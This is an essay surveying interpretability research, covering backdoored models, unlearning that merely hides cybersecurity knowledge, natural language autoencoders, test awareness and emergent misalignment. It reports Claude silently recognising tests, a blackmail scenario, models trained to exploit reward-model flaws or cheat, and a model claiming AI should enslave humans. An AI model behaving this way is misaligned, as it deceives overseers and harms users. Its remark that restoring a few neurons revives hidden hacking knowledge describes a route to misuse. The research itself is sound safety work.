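The neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested predict when a neuron will be active, but not what the model will do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used such descriptions to pick neurons in open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activate each one most, an automated description of it, and the words that its output makes more likely, without labelled examples or extra training. If the descriptions are accurate, a neuron that seems to stand for threats should respond to threats in other texts, and adding its output to the model's running total should make the model more threatening.

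Both kinds of prediction were reasonably accurate. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models about as well as trained methods did. This is decent evidence for the descriptions, since nobody had fitted the neurons to the task. But a keyword search is an easier baseline to beat than a second language model that reads the same text.

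A direction in a model's activations can detect a behaviour without controlling it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Anthropic had earlier built a probe from six simple questions that could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing their activations along a direction built from the same questions. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model won't know the trigger. Pushing the activations also damaged the models' written answers, and multiple-choice tests missed some of that damage.

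One study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether its direction will steer the model.

Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used models that other researchers had given backdoors, broad misalignment, or traits picked up from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. They found neurons behind the trained behaviours and concluded that finetuning mostly reuses functions that neurons already had. They also built auditing methods that start from the weights and search for such behaviours. Here an explanation has a clear advantage over sampling the model's outputs, which could easily miss a backdoor's trigger.

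### Knowledge that a test had missed

Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems, by training it further, and then check that its score on a test of that knowledge has fallen. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had gone through this "unlearning" and concluded that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

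The figures appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The test has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. When the models had to choose A, B, C or D, some scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of each answer. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer was still the most probable for most of the questions the model could answer before unlearning.

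Comparing probabilities is a way of sampling the model and requires no knowledge of neurons, so this part of the result mainly shows that developers had relied on a poor test. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 without examining the models' internals. They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on other removed facts that nobody could infer from the first set. Accuracy recovered to 88% of its original level.

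The neurons also show how the models hide the answers. Some methods install something like a backdoor, so that text about cybersecurity disrupts the model's calculations. Others let the answer form in the middle layers and suppress it near the end, partly by making always-active neurons 3 to 50 times stronger.

These accounts predict which changes should bring the knowledge back. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state was enough to return some of the suppressed answers to first place. For two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions with the right answer in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%. A low test score would have led people to expect the opposite. Someone who wanted to misuse such a model could also use this explanation, which is a reason to take it seriously.

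### Features and circuits

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second set of features to stand in for the model's neurons, then traced which features contributed to the next word.

When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". A reader can predict that answer from the prompt, but can't tell from it whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas or has memorized the pairing of Dallas with Austin. The graph showed features for Texas on the path from "Dallas" to "Austin". This led to the prediction that replacing these features with California ones would change the answer to "Sacramento", which it did.

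The graphs also gave a better account of the model's computation than the model's own explanation did. Asked how it added 36 and 59, the model described the method taught in school, where you carry the one, but the graph showed one path approximating the sum and another computing its last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems, such as when the model worked out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. This is a good sign, because the explanation applied to inputs quite unlike the ones that suggested it.

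However, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases are mostly successes. Even these graphs leave out much of what the model does. They take the model's attention patterns as given and leave part of each calculation in uninterpreted error terms. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so researchers have to test many others before making a claim about a general behaviour. A success rate of about a quarter is low if a safety team can't choose which prompts will matter.

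Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues make a more direct comparison in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), the work that led Google DeepMind to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that looked different from the training examples. Their baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that uses a learned weighted sum of all the activations in a layer.

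The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A classifier that used one sparse autoencoder feature fit even the training examples poorly. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap. So the readable features helped least on unfamiliar inputs, where the team had expected them to help most.

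The result is stronger evidence against one set of features than against explanation above the level of weights, since a probe's direction is also a pattern across many neurons. But the probe made better predictions on this task even though it is less explanatory than the features, because we have almost no account of what its direction responds to. In this respect it resembles the hypothetical detector of security flaws.

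### Turning activations into words

A feature's label is usually only a few words long, which leaves most of a model's state at any moment undescribed. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, is one of the newer tools meant to describe more. It estimates how a small change to a layer's activations would affect the words the model produces later, averaged over many texts. For a single activation, it lists the words that the activation pushes the model towards. In a related finding, Anthropic describes a "mental workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts that never appear in the output.

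Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar activations and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings. The new version was better at revealing intermediate steps a model used in its reasoning. This is a modest kind of prediction, because the lens can reveal a step the model hasn't written down. But this result doesn't yet show that someone using the lens could predict a surprising answer.

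Natural language autoencoders, the work of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, produce whole paragraphs. They use two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Its score is

share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

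A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Neither copy can do its job at first, so training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these notes from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the activation from the notes. This gives a score of around 0.3 to 0.4. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning rewards the ones that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor keeps improving. The final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

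The first stage trained the system on guesses from Claude Opus 4.5, which saw only the text and no activations. This got the system about halfway to its final score. Much of what an activation contains is evidently a summary of what the model has just read, so a description can be accurate about most of the activation and add nothing to what a person would learn from the prompt.

### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

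Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so it rewards true descriptions only when they improve the reconstruction. The two copies could in principle learn a code. If the verbalizer always swapped "north" and "south" and the reconstructor always swapped them back, the reconstruction could still be perfect, even though every description that mentioned either direction would be wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which is good evidence that nothing important depends on the exact wording. But the code in which "north" means south might survive translation, because the reconstructor would still decode "nord" as south. Only tests where researchers know the truth can rule out such a mistake.

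Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five such tests, in which they could tell from the set-up what an activation should contain. The descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the score of the version for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. They acknowledge that a language model given the full prompt would probably score highly on all five tests. They used the tests to compare versions of the tool, not to show an advantage over reading the prompt.

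The verbalizer often included false details, and did so at about the same rate throughout training. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. A false detail can still help the reconstructor if it indicates the right topic. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction most, followed by false claims on the right topic and then unrelated ones. Claims were more reliable when they described a text's broad theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens.

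These checks cover claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. The useful claims are about what the model is thinking, and nobody can check those this way. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it may infer what a model in that situation would plausibly think instead of reading it from the activation.

### Does Claude know when it is being tested?

The most useful claim of this sort is that Claude suspects a test without saying so, because good behaviour in a test may depend on recognising it, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, described the activation at each one, and counted the response as "aware" if a grader found awareness of a test in any of the 50 descriptions. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives several of the rates at which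 responses were counted as aware.

| Source of the responses | Share counted as aware |
| --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal use of Claude Code | 4% |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, Claude never mentioned its suspicion. But the percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 5% of responses by accident. The grader agreed with people on 97% of a sample of 186 descriptions, but even with a 3% false-alarm rate per description, it would flag most responses. The low rates in ordinary use are better evidence than the 97% agreement, because they show that false alarms are rare there.

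The researchers then made three predictions about when awareness should rise or fall. First, it should be higher on tests than in real use. It was above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, including seven where Claude said nothing about being tested. Second, it should change when they pushed Claude's activations towards or away from the idea of a test, and it changed in the predicted direction on all six tests they tried. Third, it should fall when they rewrote prompts to look more realistic. It fell or stayed the same on 11 tests, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

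In one exception, a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, Claude mentioned its suspicion that it was being tested more often than the descriptions did. The descriptions covered only fifty tokens, a small part of a long response, but even descriptions of tokens next to an explicit mention of the test often missed it.

I expect that a person who read these prompts would predict many of the same differences, since a chemistry question with four lettered options looks like an exam.

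The pushing experiment is stronger evidence, because the prompts stayed the same while the descriptions changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that asking Claude afterwards whether the conversation was a test might also work. They prefer the descriptions because asking can lead Claude to make new guesses and depends on Claude answering honestly. All three predictions are about the content of the descriptions, not directly about what Claude would do.

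### Editing a description to change the behaviour

In another experiment, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The description at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit", which Claude went on to use as its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" roughly half the time, and some of the other lines were garbled.

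That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely, a problem that a second experiment avoided. Claude had to give an odd number, but its instructions mentioned a reward for even ones, and it usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led to more odd numbers than a random push did, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers. The effect was fragile, and the original behaviour didn't appear when the researchers tried the same prompt through Anthropic's public service.

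The best prediction was about training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model would later switch to, often well before any obvious clue in the prompt. The researchers guessed that someone had translated training prompts into English and left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found examples of this. Reading the prompts would hardly have suggested this explanation, and sampling responses would have shown only that the model switched languages.

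They also tested the tool in an auditing game. An AI agent had to discover why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. The model's developers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers. Without access to the training data, agents with the descriptions found this hidden objective 12–15% of the time, according to Anthropic, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

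This is a real improvement, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The descriptions also helped agents that could search all of the model's training data. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained invented research about the supposed flaws, did well by searching alone and gained nothing from the descriptions. The verbalizer started as a copy of the oddly behaving model, so it already had the motive in its weights, and its descriptions may have come partly from there rather than from the activations. That might not matter to an auditor, but it matters to anyone who takes the descriptions as a translation of the model's thoughts.

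Researchers can also train a model to answer particular questions about an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change such a model's scores by about 10%, and that the model sometimes produced confident but fabricated answers. Explanations that depend on how a question is worded are a poor guide to behavior in unfamiliar cases.

### Character as a prediction about training

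Explanations in terms of character are the highest level, and they have had some success in predicting how training a model on one thing will affect its other behavior, which sampling can't show in advance. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. On a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never gave misaligned answers.

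The persona account explains this by saying that models learn from ordinary text to write in the voices of many kinds of character. A malicious character would slip flaws into someone's code, so training on such examples strengthens that character in every context. The account fits a control experiment in which the user asked for the same insecure code for a security class. The model trained on those requests did not become broadly misaligned, presumably because a helpful character would have written the code too.

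Because this explanation was devised after a surprising result, it has to be tested on new predictions. If the implied character matters, telling a model that a bad behaviour is acceptable should stop that behaviour from leading to misalignment in other situations. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this in 2025 on models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. When the training instructions said that cheating was allowed, the models still cheated, but their misalignment in other situations fell by 75–90%. Someone who looked only at how often the models cheated would not have expected this drop.

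*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) describes a sparse autoencoder feature in GPT-4o that is active for quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the model misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models made them behave better. In some models trained on mostly good examples, the feature became more active before the usual test questions revealed any problem, so sparse autoencoder features were useful for predicting misalignment even though they did poorly at detecting harmful prompts.

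*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, measured how well directions in a model's activations predict changes in its behaviour. They computed a direction for each of three traits (evil, flattery and making things up) from the difference between the model's activations when it showed the trait and when it didn't. After training on various datasets, the change in activations along a trait's direction had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 with the change in how much the model showed that trait. Directions for other traits gave correlations of 0.34 to 0.86. A trait's own direction was therefore a better predictor, but some of what it predicted was probably a general decline in behaviour.

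They could also predict these changes before training by measuring how much further a dataset's answers pointed along a direction than the model's own answers to the same prompts. This picked out some examples that a language model had classified as harmless. Predicting the next reply was less impressive. Activations at the end of a prompt had a correlation of around 0.8 with how much of a trait the reply would show, but most of this came from differences between kinds of prompt, such as those that encouraged the trait and those that discouraged it, which anyone could tell apart by reading them.

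Directions that represent a model's character can also help control its behavior. In a demonstration on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring models' internals, limiting how far a Llama model's activations drift from its usual assistant character makes its replies less harmful and less flattering.

### When training on good behaviour stays narrow

Good examples often fail to change a model's whole character, even though we would expect them to if bad examples can. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers who expected a general description of character to produce a general improvement would have been wrong in those cases.

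Defenders of the persona account could reply that a chatbot already has a mostly helpful character, which can account for new examples of good behaviour with hardly any change. Examples of sabotage are harder to reconcile with that character, and changing it is one way to accommodate them. Yet even the model trained on insecure code gave acceptable answers to most of the chosen questions. Saying that a model has become malicious doesn't predict which questions will get malicious answers, just as saying that it is honest doesn't predict when it will be dishonest.

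Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) give some idea of what makes good behaviour carry over from training to new situations. They wanted older Claude models to behave better in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their own dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the test required it to act rather than advise. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

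Anyone who tested the first model only on dilemmas like those in its training would have thought the problem was solved. The results suggest that training generalizes further when it includes reasons that apply in many situations, but advice, documents and stories also differ from the test cases in other ways. Researchers could test the explanation by writing two sets of advice that recommend the same actions, one with good reasons and one without, and predicting before training which model will do better in the audits.
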